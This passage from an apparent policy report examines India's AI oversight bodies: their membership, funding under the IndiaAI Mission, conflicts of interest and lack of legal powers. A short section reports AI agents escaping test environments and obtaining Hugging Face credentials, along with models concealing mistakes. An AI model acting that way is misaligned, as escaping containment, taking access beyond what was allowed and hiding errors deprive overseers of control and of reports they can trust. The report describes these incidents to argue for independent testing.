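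ACT also asked the AIGEG and the TPEC to keep Indian policy consistent with international standards, so that a small firm would not need a separate compliance programme for each country. The TPEC could give useful advice on this practical question. ACT clearly has an interest in the answer, but so do the associations with seats.

A column in ThePrint complained that industry and academia had no permanent seats on the AIGEG. The TPEC partly addresses this by giving them seats, but it advises the AIGEG and does not make the decisions. The columnist also wanted named industry leaders instead of "rotating nominees", but MeitY's order allows the three associations to send such nominees.

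Industry should have a place on the committee, but half the seats is too many when civil society has none. Adding two or three members would largely fix this, and the committee would still be smaller than the AIGEG.

### An official in charge of the experts

The Guidelines recommended including current or former officials among the experts but did not suggest that one should be in charge. An official does lead the TPEC, which reverses the arrangement on the drafting committee, which Ravindran chaired with MeitY officials as members.

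MeitY's secretary both leads the advisory committee and convenes the AIGEG, the group that the committee advises. This is an advantage because many expert committees write reports that ministers never read, and the secretary is well placed to get a paper onto the AIGEG's agenda.

The risk is that the AIGEG hears only the advice that the ministry likes. If the two professors thought a government AI project was unsafe and the secretary disagreed, the order would not oblige the secretary to pass on their objection. The order also does not provide for dissenting opinions or require the TPEC to publish its advice. The PSA, who sits on the AIGEG, could raise a scientific objection there, but only after learning of it. An academic chair, with the secretary as an ordinary member, would have kept most of the advantage and reduced the risk.

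MeitY has not explained the size of industry's share, the lack of civil society members or the choice of chair. Its announcement calls the experts "carefully selected" and describes the overall design as a way to keep strategic, technical and policy decisions consistent. No reply from the members had surfaced by early December 2026.

### How the committee's work differs from the institute's

The AISI provides technical expertise, as the TPEC does. According to the law firm JSA (2025), the TPEC gives technical input into policy, for instance on how to classify risks or amend laws, while the AISI does research, tests systems and drafts standards. The TPEC advises only the AIGEG, whereas the AISI is also supposed to help regulators and companies.

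Suppose a new model can copy a person's voice from a few seconds of speech, and criminals use it to phone people's parents and ask for money. The AISI could test how well detection tools recognise the fake voices in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, and draft a standard for such tools. The TPEC would use those results to explain to the AIGEG how serious the problem is. It would also advise on whether fraud and telecom law already cover it, what other governments have done, and what India might propose abroad. The AIGEG could then ask the Department of Telecommunications to act. A police officer who investigates phone fraud would be very useful when the TPEC prepares its advice.

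The Guidelines themselves divide the work less clearly. The drafting committee asked the AIGG, the TPEC and the AISI each to look at emerging risks and regulatory gaps. It also wanted the AISI to send the other two bodies risk assessments, updates on industry compliance and policy recommendations, so the AISI could advise the AIGEG without going through the TPEC. Some overlap is useful because a second opinion may catch a mistake, especially when an official chairs the group that gave the first. But someone still has to decide which body investigates a new risk first, and the TPEC's order does not mention the AISI.

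The TPEC also depends on evidence from others. The order that set it up provides no staff, budget or laboratory, and its members have other jobs, so the committee can interpret safety test results but cannot run the tests itself.

### No published advice

In April 2026, Tech Observer reported that MeitY had not announced the TPEC's first meetings or priorities. By early December, neither a record of a meeting nor any advice from the committee had become public. The TPEC may well have met in private, since MeitY announced it as a "standing" body and the order sets no timetable or duty to report.

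Nadkarni wrote in April that the TPEC's work would shape how India regulates AI and what companies have to do to comply. The committee will have that influence only if the AIGEG asks for its advice and follows it, and the order requires neither. In a column that August, Nadkarni mentioned the TPEC only as a body that supports the AIGEG.

S. Krishnan, who chairs the TPEC as MeitY's secretary, had already said on 9 July that the government would consult different groups and start drafting AI regulation, a subject within the TPEC's remit. It is not publicly known whether the TPEC had advised that existing law was no longer enough. In December MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models when its consultation paper was delayed, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The Guidelines list new AI capabilities first among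 the subjects on which the TPEC should brief the government.

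## What is the AI Safety Institute meant to do, and what has it done?

The TPEC relies largely on the AISI for technical evidence. The government had announced the institute in January 2025, nine months before the Guidelines, so the drafting committee only had to ask for "adequate resources" and suggest a long list of tasks. By early December 2026, the government had approved 13 research projects under the programme that includes the AISI, but no model evaluation, benchmark or guidance in the institute's own name had appeared.

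### An institute that was hard to find

In 2024 the government consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about what an AI safety institute should cover and how it should operate, according to a December answer in the upper house of Parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). That month, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued that the institute should advise policymakers and companies as well as test systems, and that it should use a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office works through outside organisations.

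The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025). IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) reports that he also announced access to more than 18,000 graphics processors (the chips used to train and run AI models) and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. The institute would be part of Safe and Trusted AI, one of the IndiaAI Mission's seven parts, and do research based on Indian data and suited to the country's languages and society.

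Official descriptions of the AISI's status have since been inconsistent. In evidence reproduced in the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's March 2026 report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, MeitY wrote both that the institute "has been launched" and that it "will be set up" with its partners. MeitY probably wrote this in 2025, since nearby passages treat a summit in February of that year as recent. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's explainer on the Guidelines listed the AISI among the new institutions they recommended establishing, although the Guidelines themselves call it "recently established". According to a summary by the exam-preparation site Ease My Prep, the government announced in July 2026 that it had set up the institute.

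On 1 October 2026, the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. India already has an institute in the sense of a name, a mandate and a place in a government programme. The headline is closer to the truth if "institute" means a group of researchers who test AI models and publish what they find.

No AISI director or staff list had surfaced by early December 2026. When IndiaAI, the MeitY division that carries out the IndiaAI Mission, looked for partners in 2025, it directed questions to a fellow at the ministry. The fellow's email address suggests that they worked on the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. The AISI may have its own staff now, but this is hard to tell from what the government has made public.

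### How the hub and its partners are supposed to work

The AI Knowledge Consortium's newsletter, *Neural Network*, described the AISI as a "virtual hub" to bring together universities, industry and policymakers. It appears to be part of MeitY, because the IndiaAI Mission "incubated" it and IndiaAI handled the applications from partners.

On 9 May 2025, IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners, and it later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. Universities, research institutes, government agencies, start-ups, companies and trusts could all apply. Applicants had to show they had technical expertise in AI and the necessary infrastructure. Each organisation could submit only one proposal, although IndiaAI encouraged joint applications that made clear who would do what.

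Each chosen partner would create an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The AISI would assign work to each cell based on the partner's expertise and the areas it had offered to cover, and could change the assignments as new needs arose. The partners would receive grants from the Safe and Trusted AI programme, which has about 0.2 per cent of the Mission's five-year budget.

Suppose the health ministry wanted to know whether a chatbot gave pregnant women safe advice in Odia. The hub could ask a university in Odisha to collect realistic questions and a medical institute to grade the answers. A third partner could check whether small changes in wording made the chatbot give dangerous advice. The hub would combine the results and send them to the ministry.

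This model suits a country with many languages and a lot of expertise spread across its universities, and it is cheaper and quicker than hiring a large team. But no single partner has to be responsible for the whole result, so the hub needs people who can design a test and notice when a cell has run it badly.

Conflicts of interest are another risk, because companies can be partners. A company that sells AI systems might help design the test its own products have to pass. IndiaAI could avoid this by giving the work to someone else, but outsiders can't check the assignments without knowing who the partners are. No list of chosen partners had surfaced by early December 2026, 17 months after applications closed.

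### The ten jobs in the Guidelines

The drafting committee wanted the AISI to be the "main body" guiding the safe development and use of AI in India. MeitY's Guidelines suggest ten functions for the institute, ranging from technical research to diplomacy.

Four of them concern research and tools. Like the AIGG and the TPEC, the AISI should analyse new risks and gaps in regulation. It should forecast AI's effects on society and study issues in online safety, privacy, data governance, jobs and competition. It should also encourage people to use safety tools, such as tests for bias, by offering them through open platforms. A small lender could then check its loan model with a free tool instead of building one. Finally, the institute should work with companies on tools for law enforcement, which might include software that helps police identify fake recordings.

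None of the ten functions is to test AI systems, although the committee gave the AISI that job in the text before the list, and S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, mentioned safety testing in the foreword. The list includes only testing frameworks and evaluation metrics, which others could use to test systems. The AISI could therefore carry out all ten functions without publishing an evaluation of how any particular system performed.

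The work on standards and guidance consists of drafting codes, standards and tests with regulators, giving practical advice to organisations that reduce risks voluntarily, and training people in AI safety. A draft standard for speech recognition on government helplines, for example, would need to define how to measure errors, perhaps as the share of words the system gets wrong. It would also need recordings of men and women from different regions, in each language the helpline serves, and a limit on how much worse the system could perform for one group than for callers as a whole. The Bureau of Indian Standards could then turn the draft into a national standard.

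The AISI is meant to support the rest of the government by coordinating with ministries and regulators on safety and by reporting to the AIGG and the TPEC. It would have difficulty providing updates on industry's compliance, because the committee wanted companies to publish reports on the risks of their AI systems but share any sensitive parts confidentially with "relevant regulators", and the AISI is not a regulator.

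The tenth function is to represent India in international forums.

The committee also recommended a dedicated secretariat for research, drafting and training, which would give the hub some capacity of its own. As of early December 2026, there was no known announcement that MeitY had created it.

### Testing without a right of access

The Guidelines let the AISI test systems and advise people about them, but do not let it demand a model, inspect a company's records, order a repair or stop a release. The AISI can test a system only if the system is publicly available or if the developer, or an organisation using it, agrees to provide access.

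If the AISI found that a hiring tool ranked women below equally qualified men, it could tell the company, warn the labour ministry and publish the result, but it could not make the company withdraw the tool. A company that expected a bad result could also refuse to cooperate without penalty.

In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing firm AiEnsured, called for an independent body that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay unsafe releases. The AISI has none of these powers. AiEnsured would probably gain business from compulsory testing, but that does not make the argument wrong.

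Companies may be more willing to discuss faults with the AISI if it remains advisory and cannot punish them. It could also begin work immediately, whereas a regulator would need a law. But participation would be voluntary, and the AISI has offered developers no obvious reason to take part.

### Thirteen projects

IndiaAI has chosen safety projects in two rounds. It selected eight in the first round, covering machine unlearning, synthetic data, bias mitigation, privacy tools, explainable AI, governance testing, ethical certification and algorithm auditing, according to the trade report *Government launches second round of EoI for Indian organisations*.

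IndiaAI opened the second round on 10 December 2024 and announced five winners on 7 October 2025. They were chosen from more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Three of the winners are working on deepfakes. None of the five titles concerns watermarking or labelling, although IndiaAI had listed that as a theme.

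The table lists the nine projects for which official announcements or Ease My Prep's summary identify a team. The descriptions are based largely on the projects' titles.

| Round | Project or subject | Team | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model |
| First | Medical AI | NIT Raipur | Reduce bias |
| First | Federated learning | IIT Delhi | Train a model without pooling private data |
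| First | Explainable AI for security | DIAT, a defence institute | Make a system's results easier to understand |
| Second | Saakshya | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Detect deepfakes using several AI agents |
| Second | AI Vishleshak | IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's forensic service | Detect fake audio and video, and forged signatures |
| Second | Voice detection | IIT Kharagpur | Recognise cloned voices in real time |
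| Second | Gender bias in farming models | Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Build public resources for measuring bias |
| Second | Anvil | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | Probe generative AI for security weaknesses |

Machine unlearning addresses a problem that the data protection act creates for AI developers. Suppose a hospital has trained a model on 100,000 patients' records and must erase one of them. Deleting the record from the database does not remove its influence from the model, because training on it has already changed the model's internal numbers. The hospital could retrain the model on the other records, but that might be very expensive. An unlearning method instead adjusts the existing model so that it behaves almost as if it had never been trained on the record. A tester can then try to work out from the model's answers whether the record was in the original data.

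Federated learning protects records at an earlier stage. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the changes in the model's numbers to a central server. The server combines the changes and returns an improved model, so no hospital has to hand over its records. The changes can still reveal something about the patients, so developers often add other protections.

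AI Vishleshak may be the most practical of the five second-round projects, since one of its partners is a forensic service that might use it. Its developers want the detector to catch kinds of fakes that were not in its training data, and to resist forgers who alter a file to fool it. These are the right aims, because a detector that recognises only older kinds of fakes would be of little use to a court.

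The farming project comes closest to a benchmark for Indian conditions. A tester might ask a model the same question about crop loans as a man and then as a woman, and compare the advice. The institute's research was supposed to reflect India's linguistic diversity, but no first-round theme or second-round title specifically concerns performance in Indian languages, and no AISI benchmark for those languages had surfaced by early December 2026.

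Counting all 13 projects as the AISI's work is also generous. IndiaAI chose the first eight before the minister announced the institute, and when it announced the other five, it credited the Safe and Trusted AI programme without mentioning the AISI. The Guidelines likewise treat the projects as continuing work by the Mission. But the AISI's partners are supposed to take up projects under the same programme, so the institute's work is hard to separate from the programme's.

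So far the government has announced which projects it selected, but not their results. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described tools and frameworks as "being developed". The July 2026 total of 13 projects equals the eight and five already chosen, so the government had apparently added none in the nine months since October. Some teams may have published academic papers, but by early December no official figures had surfaced for how accurately the deepfake detectors work or how many organisations use any of the tools.

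### The summit and the international network

The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 gave India a good opportunity to show other governments what the AISI could do. On 11 December 2025, the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras and the IndiaAI Mission held a preparatory conference in Chennai, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025). It was an official event of the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. According to the programme for CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, researchers, officials, companies and civil society groups were to discuss how to put safety principles into practice.

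The university centre and the Mission were the named hosts, so the conference is evidence of Indian work on AI safety but not necessarily of work by the AISI. During the summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called the AISI a "dedicated mechanism" for the ethical, safe and responsible deployment of AI, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026). He listed it with watermarking and stronger data protection as part of India's response to deepfakes and other misuse. No evaluation or technical report released by the AISI at the summit had been found by early December.

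The Guidelines also asked the AISI to represent India in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which governments compare testing methods and run joint exercises. Nine countries and the European Union founded the network in November 2024. India, which had not yet announced its institute, was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

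The committee wrote of "India's participation" in the network, which could mean that India was already taking part or that the committee expected it to. As of early December 2026, no confirmation had surfaced that India had become a member. Membership would be useful even to a small institute because other members could share tests for dangerous capabilities. India could contribute tests in languages that few other members have the expertise to cover.

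### Could the AISI evaluate a frontier model?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time, and most come from American companies. A thorough evaluation requires access to the model, suitable experts, enough computing power and a secure place to work. Ideally, testers get the model before its public release, so that the developer can fix any problems they find. They also need a version without the usual safeguards. Otherwise, when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers may not be able to tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter blocked that particular request.

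Computing power is probably the smallest obstacle. The Press Information Bureau reported that by February 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had made more than 38,000 graphics processors available through its subsidised service. A fraction of them could run a large model for testing, and the AISI would need even fewer if the developer kept the model on its own servers.

India also has many capable AI researchers, including those at the institutes in the table. It is less clear whether the AISI has assembled the mix of people that frontier testing needs. A team assessing cyberattacks, for instance, needs experienced hackers as well as machine-learning specialists. Anvil, the project on security weaknesses in generative AI, might provide some of that expertise, but the AISI does not appear to have published a frontier evaluation that outsiders could use to judge its expertise.

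Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, publishes studies of leading models and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a similar agreement between India's AISI and a developer, or of a developer giving the Indian institute a model before release.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced plans for a laboratory in India. Its first projects could include government portals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026). Using a company's model to improve public services does not in itself let government researchers look for the model's faults, but it might give India some leverage to ask for that access.

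The American government can also decide who gets access. In June 2026 its export-control order forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). Krishnan then asked Washington for protection against sudden interruptions (ANI news agency, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). Indian officials said they had received a pledge that access would continue (Seth, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, 2026). A few days later, however, Indian government sources told ANI that the Americans were still working through approvals and wanted restrictions before wide distribution (*US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks*, 2026).

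On 3 July Krishnan said India was also seeking access to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's joint effort with other large companies to secure critical software. India wanted to use Anthropic's technology to stress-test its digital infrastructure. According to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), Krishnan estimated that models India already had could do 60 to 70 per cent of the work, and said testing had begun. That exercise looks for weaknesses in Indian systems and would not show whether the model itself might deceive its users or break out of a test environment.

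The AISI can start by testing open-weight models, which it can download and run on Indian computers without anyone's permission. In tests of cyber skills, Britain's institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap is similar for other skills, the AISI could study capabilities not far behind the frontier, but its warnings would come after closed models with those capabilities were already in use.

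### Critics and the government's answer

Calls for independent testing grew in September 2026, after AI agents escaped from test environments and one group obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour that month, including models concealing mistakes.

Ravindran, who sits on the TPEC, the government's own expert committee, was among those asking for more. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access to them. Ravindran's support is significant because it shows that even a committee member evidently did not think India yet had all the checks it needed.

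Critics disagree about which systems to test first. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India mostly deploys other countries' models, so a general AI law could burden start-ups. Mangalwedhe would keep rules for developers voluntary until an Indian laboratory trained a frontier-scale model or a deployed system caused systemic harm, but would make rules binding for uses such as hiring, credit and public services. Mangalwedhe considered the ability to test systems independently more urgent than another set of principles. Padmanabhuni thought foreign models already needed testing for Indian accents, castes, religions and social conditions.

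The government's general answer is that it has no reason to slow down, because India is focusing on applications and models that meet people's needs. By early December, no direct reply had surfaced to the claim that India still lacks a working safety institute.

That answer is a reasonable guide to what the AISI should test first. Wrong advice from an Odia-language health chatbot is a more immediate problem for India than most of the cyber skills measured in laboratory tests, and foreign institutes are unlikely to look for it. But that answer is a poor reason to leave the testing of frontier models to others, since an Indian application built on a foreign model can inherit that model's faults. The focus on applications also doesn't explain the lack of published results, because the AISI could test Indian applications without access to any unreleased model.

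## How do the bodies depend on the IndiaAI Mission and its ministry?

Of the three bodies, only the AISI is part of the IndiaAI Mission. MeitY created the AIGEG and the TPEC by separate orders, and neither needs the Mission to exist. But MeitY also runs the Mission, so the same minister and the same top official promote Indian AI and lead the bodies that are supposed to judge its risks.

### What the Mission pays for

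The cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024, with a five-year term and a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the time). The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Financial Outlay to Benefit Kerala* (2024) named seven programmes, or "pillars". The government gave the amount for each in a Rajya Sabha answer in December 2024.

| Pillar | Main purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
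|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Cheap access to graphics processors | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Money for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Courses, student support and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for public needs | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Shared data for building models | 199.55 | 1.9% |
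| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety projects and, later, the AISI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | Administration | 102.69 | 1.0% |

In the foreword to MeitY's Guidelines, S. Krishnan wrote that "the success of all Mission pillars" depends on safety and trust. Yet the Mission gives its safety pillar about $2.5 million over five years, a fifth of what it set aside for overheads.

The cabinet also approved that pillar almost eleven months before the minister announced the AISI. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI Mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* describes the pillar's purpose as paying for tools, self-assessment checklists for developers, and governance guidelines. A week after the announcement, the government gave Parliament the same figure of ₹20.46 crore in an answer (Rajya Sabha, 2025), so the pillar seems to have received no new money for the institute.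 The AISI also shares the pillar with the 13 research projects. If those projects received the whole amount, each would get about ₹1.6 crore and the AISI would get nothing.

The budget understates the AISI's resources a little, because the institute could use the processors that the Mission already subsidises. It would still have to pay people to design the tests.

The Mission has spent much less than the cabinet approved. For 2024–25 (India's financial year starts in April), the government budgeted ₹552 crore and then cut this to ₹173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. The Mission spent only ₹19.24 crore that year, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Indian policy research institution Takshashila. For 2025–26, the government budgeted ₹2,000 crore and later cut this to ₹800 crore.

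The Mission's budget for 2026–27 is ₹1,000 crore. TelecomLive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* reports that officials described the reduction from ₹2,000 crore as deliberate, while experts warned that India could fall behind. The new budget is still a quarter higher than the previous year's revised figure. Even if the Mission spends all of it, it will have used only about 18 per cent of its total budget by March 2027, three years into a five-year term. No figure for the AISI's own spending had become public by early December 2026.

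### Where each body belongs

Not all three bodies are part of the Mission, though it is easy to assume they are. In November 2025, Digital India announced that MeitY had released the Guidelines "under the IndiaAI Mission", and the Press Information Bureau's explainer lists the AIGG, the TPEC and the AISI together as new institutions. Four of the eleven members of the committee that drafted the Guidelines also held posts at the Mission: Abhishek Singh, then its chief executive; Kavita Bhatia, then its chief operating officer; Kalika Bali, its adviser on safe and trusted AI; and Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan, a manager.

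But the Guidelines place only the AISI inside the Mission. Krishnan writes in the foreword that the Mission "instituted" it, and the glossary defines it as an institution under the Mission. The drafting committee proposed that MeitY itself set up the TPEC and that the AIGG be an inter-ministerial body. The IndiaAI portal likewise describes the AIGEG as a group for the whole government, although the portal belongs to the Mission.

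The difference affects who can change or close each body. MeitY can alter the AIGEG or the TPEC with another memorandum, whatever happens to the Mission. The AISI relies on the Mission for grants, partners and probably staff. The AIGEG could in principle question how little of the Mission's money goes to safety.

The Mission has little independence from the ministry. It is run by IndiaAI, an "Independent Business Division" of the Digital India Corporation, which is a not-for-profit company that the ministry set up. "Independent" means that IndiaAI is a separate unit of the company. Ministry officials hold senior posts in the division.

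### The same people in several posts

Ashwini Vaishnaw, as IT minister, is responsible for the Mission and chairs the AIGEG. Krishnan, as MeitY's secretary, convenes the AIGEG and chairs the TPEC.

Suppose the two professors on the TPEC wanted every model the Mission had funded to pass a safety test before release. Krishnan would chair their discussion and could take the proposal to the AIGEG, where Vaishnaw would preside over the decision. If the AIGEG agreed, Krishnan's ministry would have to apply the test to its own programme, and Vaishnaw would have to explain any delay in launching the models.

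The Mission's chief executive has no seat on the AIGEG or the TPEC. Abhishek Singh held that post until the government moved him to the National Testing Agency, which runs entrance exams. According to *Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI Mission named director general of National Testing Agency* (2026), the transfer order of 31 March named no successor. The Mission therefore probably had no chief executive when MeitY created the two bodies two weeks later.

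In June the government made Saurabh Vijay chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission as an "additional charge", according to IndianMandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026). Vijay also runs the Unique Identification Authority of India, which issues Aadhaar identity numbers. Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, became chief operating officer at about the same time, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO* (2026). The AISI has no publicly known director, so Vijay appears to be the official most directly responsible for it.

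### The conflict of interest

The Internet Freedom Foundation's objection to bodies in MeitY's "administrative orbit" rests on more than tidy organisation. Set out in full, the argument would go something like this:

1. MeitY has a stake in the success of Indian AI models and in the wider use of AI.
2. MeitY's leaders also lead the AIGEG and the TPEC, and its Mission funds the AISI.
3. If one of these bodies found that a model backed by the Mission was unsafe, the finding would embarrass the ministry and might cost it money.
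4. Nobody outside MeitY can force the three bodies to look for such problems or to publish what they find.
5. So the bodies will probably be too lenient towards the AI that MeitY supports.

MeitY has a stake in Indian AI development through the Mission. By August 2026 the Mission had chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Takshashila puts the computing subsidies at more than ₹1,100 crore, with over 85 per cent going to Indian generative models. That total is more than fifty times the safety pillar's allocation, though it probably includes money promised but not yet paid, since it exceeds the Mission's expected spending up to March 2026.

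The government may also soon own shares in an AI company. It was set to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam, a start-up that builds Indian language models, in connection with subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the $1.5 billion valuation the newspaper reported, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the safety pillar's entire five-year budget.

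The government might also help these companies find customers. In November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. If it does, the quality of safety testing for Indian models will matter much more, because those sectors will have fewer alternatives.

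The people who lead the oversight bodies also promote AI in public. In June, Krishnan launched Varya, a video-generating model built by the start-up Avataar.ai with the Mission's support. He said it showed that "India won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature", as quoted in The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). Vaishnaw has promoted the wider use of AI in farming, health and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. Promoting AI is a proper part of the job for an IT minister or a senior official, which makes it awkward for them to oversee it as well.

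The third premise is an inference about how people would behave. No evidence has surfaced that Varya is unsafe, but the Mission funds both video generation and deepfake detection, which shows how the problem could arise. Suppose the AISI found that another Mission-backed generator readily made fake videos of real politicians. Publishing the result would warn the public but also raise doubts about MeitY's decision to fund the model. Officials could be too lenient without suppressing the report, for example by testing foreign models first or repeatedly giving the developer more time.

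There is no known case of MeitY burying a safety finding. That is weak reassurance, though, since the AISI has published no evaluations.

The fourth premise is mostly right. The PSA and the Chief Economic Adviser sit on the AIGEG and could object to a decision, and members of Parliament can ask ministers questions. But these objections and questions don't guarantee that anyone will run a test or release the results, because none of the three bodies has a known duty to publish.

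### The case for keeping it in one ministry

MeitY's defenders can fairly reply that it has the knowledge, money and computing power to act fast. Its officials know which Indian models are in development long before the public does. The Mission could give the AISI early access to these models and make subsidised computing conditional on a safety test. A separate agency would have to negotiate for that access or wait for a law. MeitY also created the AIGEG and the TPEC within about five months of publishing the Guidelines.

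The funding argument for keeping the AISI inside the Mission is weakened by how little of MeitY's large AI budget goes to safety and by the Mission's failure to spend most of its total budget. MeitY set up its committees quickly, but the AISI's partners are still not public. No rule requiring safety tests in return for subsidised computing had become public by early December 2026, though such a rule would be one of the best reasons to keep the AISI inside the Mission.

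The regulators, not the three bodies, enforce the law. If a bank used a Mission-backed model to score borrowers and the model discriminated against women, the RBI could act without asking Vaishnaw or Krishnan, even though MeitY has an interest in the model's success.

This works well for banking and securities, but less well for a video generator sold to the public. MeitY administers the Information Technology Act and its rules on deepfakes, so the ministry that funds the model also administers the main law on its misuse. The Data Protection Board can act on personal data, but MeitY is its parent ministry. Even the RBI may need technical evidence from the AISI to tell whether a complicated model is at fault.

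Britain's AI Security Institute also belongs to a department that promotes AI, yet it publishes studies of leading models. This suggests that the AISI could be credible without leaving MeitY. A protected budget and a duty to publish its evaluations, including those of Mission-backed models, would remove much of the conflict of interest. Such measures are harder to apply to the AIGEG and the TPEC, because they mostly make judgements and give advice, in which leniency is difficult to spot.

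### When the Mission ends

A five-year term would take the Mission to about March 2029. On 30 January 2026, however, Vaishnaw said that the first phase would end in five or six months and that "AI Mission 2.0" would follow with much more money, according to Athrady's *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding* (2026). The ministry was to consult on the plan first. In February, Vaishnaw said that the new phase would focus on research and innovation, and announced another 20,000 graphics processors for the shared pool, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon* (2026).

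The schedule appears to have slipped. In late November, an official statement still described the new Chariot-1 models as a product of the IndiaAI Mission, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). No cabinet approval or budget for a second phase had been made public by early December.

No known document specifies what happens to the AISI when the first phase ends. The Guidelines call for "adequate resources" but give no amount, no source of money beyond the Mission and no legal basis that would outlast it. The simplest solution would be to keep the safety pillar in Mission 2.0, preferably with a larger share of the funding. MeitY could also make the AISI a permanent office with its own line in the ministry's budget, which would suit an institute whose standards and tests need regular updating.

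If MeitY does neither, the AISI could lose its only known funding while the AIGEG and the TPEC continue to operate. Those two bodies would then need another source for the risk assessments that the AISI is meant to give them under the Guidelines.

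## What power do these bodies have over ministries, regulators and companies?

The AIGEG, the TPEC and the AISI cannot fine a company, license a product or force anyone to hand over documents. MeitY set up the first two by office memoranda that cite no act of Parliament, and the AISI is part of a spending programme. Other parts of the government have such powers, and most had them long before the Guidelines. The new bodies' influence therefore depends on persuading ministries and regulators to act.

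### Orders without an act behind them

The AIGEG's only legal basis is a memorandum from MeitY, which the ministry can replace or withdraw. By contrast, Parliament created SEBI, the securities regulator, through an act that sets out what it may demand from brokers and how it may punish them. Brokers who disagree with its decisions can appeal to a tribunal.

The lack of legal force matters least between ministries, which often work together without it. If the AIGEG agreed that telecom companies should label AI-generated calls, the telecommunications secretary could have the department start work on a rule. But a ministry that disagreed could ignore the group, and the IT minister would then have to take the dispute to the cabinet.

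The AIGEG has even less power over the regulators, which have no seats on it. The central government can give the RBI and SEBI policy directions under the acts that govern them, but an AIGEG decision does not count as one. To have one issued, the group would first have to convince the finance ministry, which deals with both regulators.

### How a guideline could bind a company

One of the AIGEG's tasks is to "issue guidelines to ensure that firms are held accountable" for obeying Indian law. Without a statute, the group can only explain what the law already requires and recommend ways to comply. The drafting committee wanted a master circular listing the regulations that apply to AI, which might save a start-up a large legal bill.

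A guideline would become binding if an agency with legal powers adopted it. Suppose the AIGEG advised firms to give reasons whenever they use AI to reject someone's application. The RBI could turn this advice into a direction to banks, and SEBI could add it to its regulations for brokers. Ministries could write it into their contracts with suppliers. A judge might treat the guideline as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. But a company whose app screens tenants for private landlords has no regulator and no government contract, so it could probably ignore the advice unless somebody sued.

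MeitY's own main tool is the Information Technology Act. MeitY's 2021 rules require online platforms to take certain precautions, and a platform that doesn't can lose its protection from liability for what users post. In February 2026 MeitY extended the rules to AI-generated content. Platforms must now detect, label and restrict harmful AI-generated material, according to Nadkarni. By April MeitY had also proposed labels that stay visible throughout a video. The Editors Guild of India and other press bodies wanted it to withdraw the draft, which they saw as a threat to press freedom.

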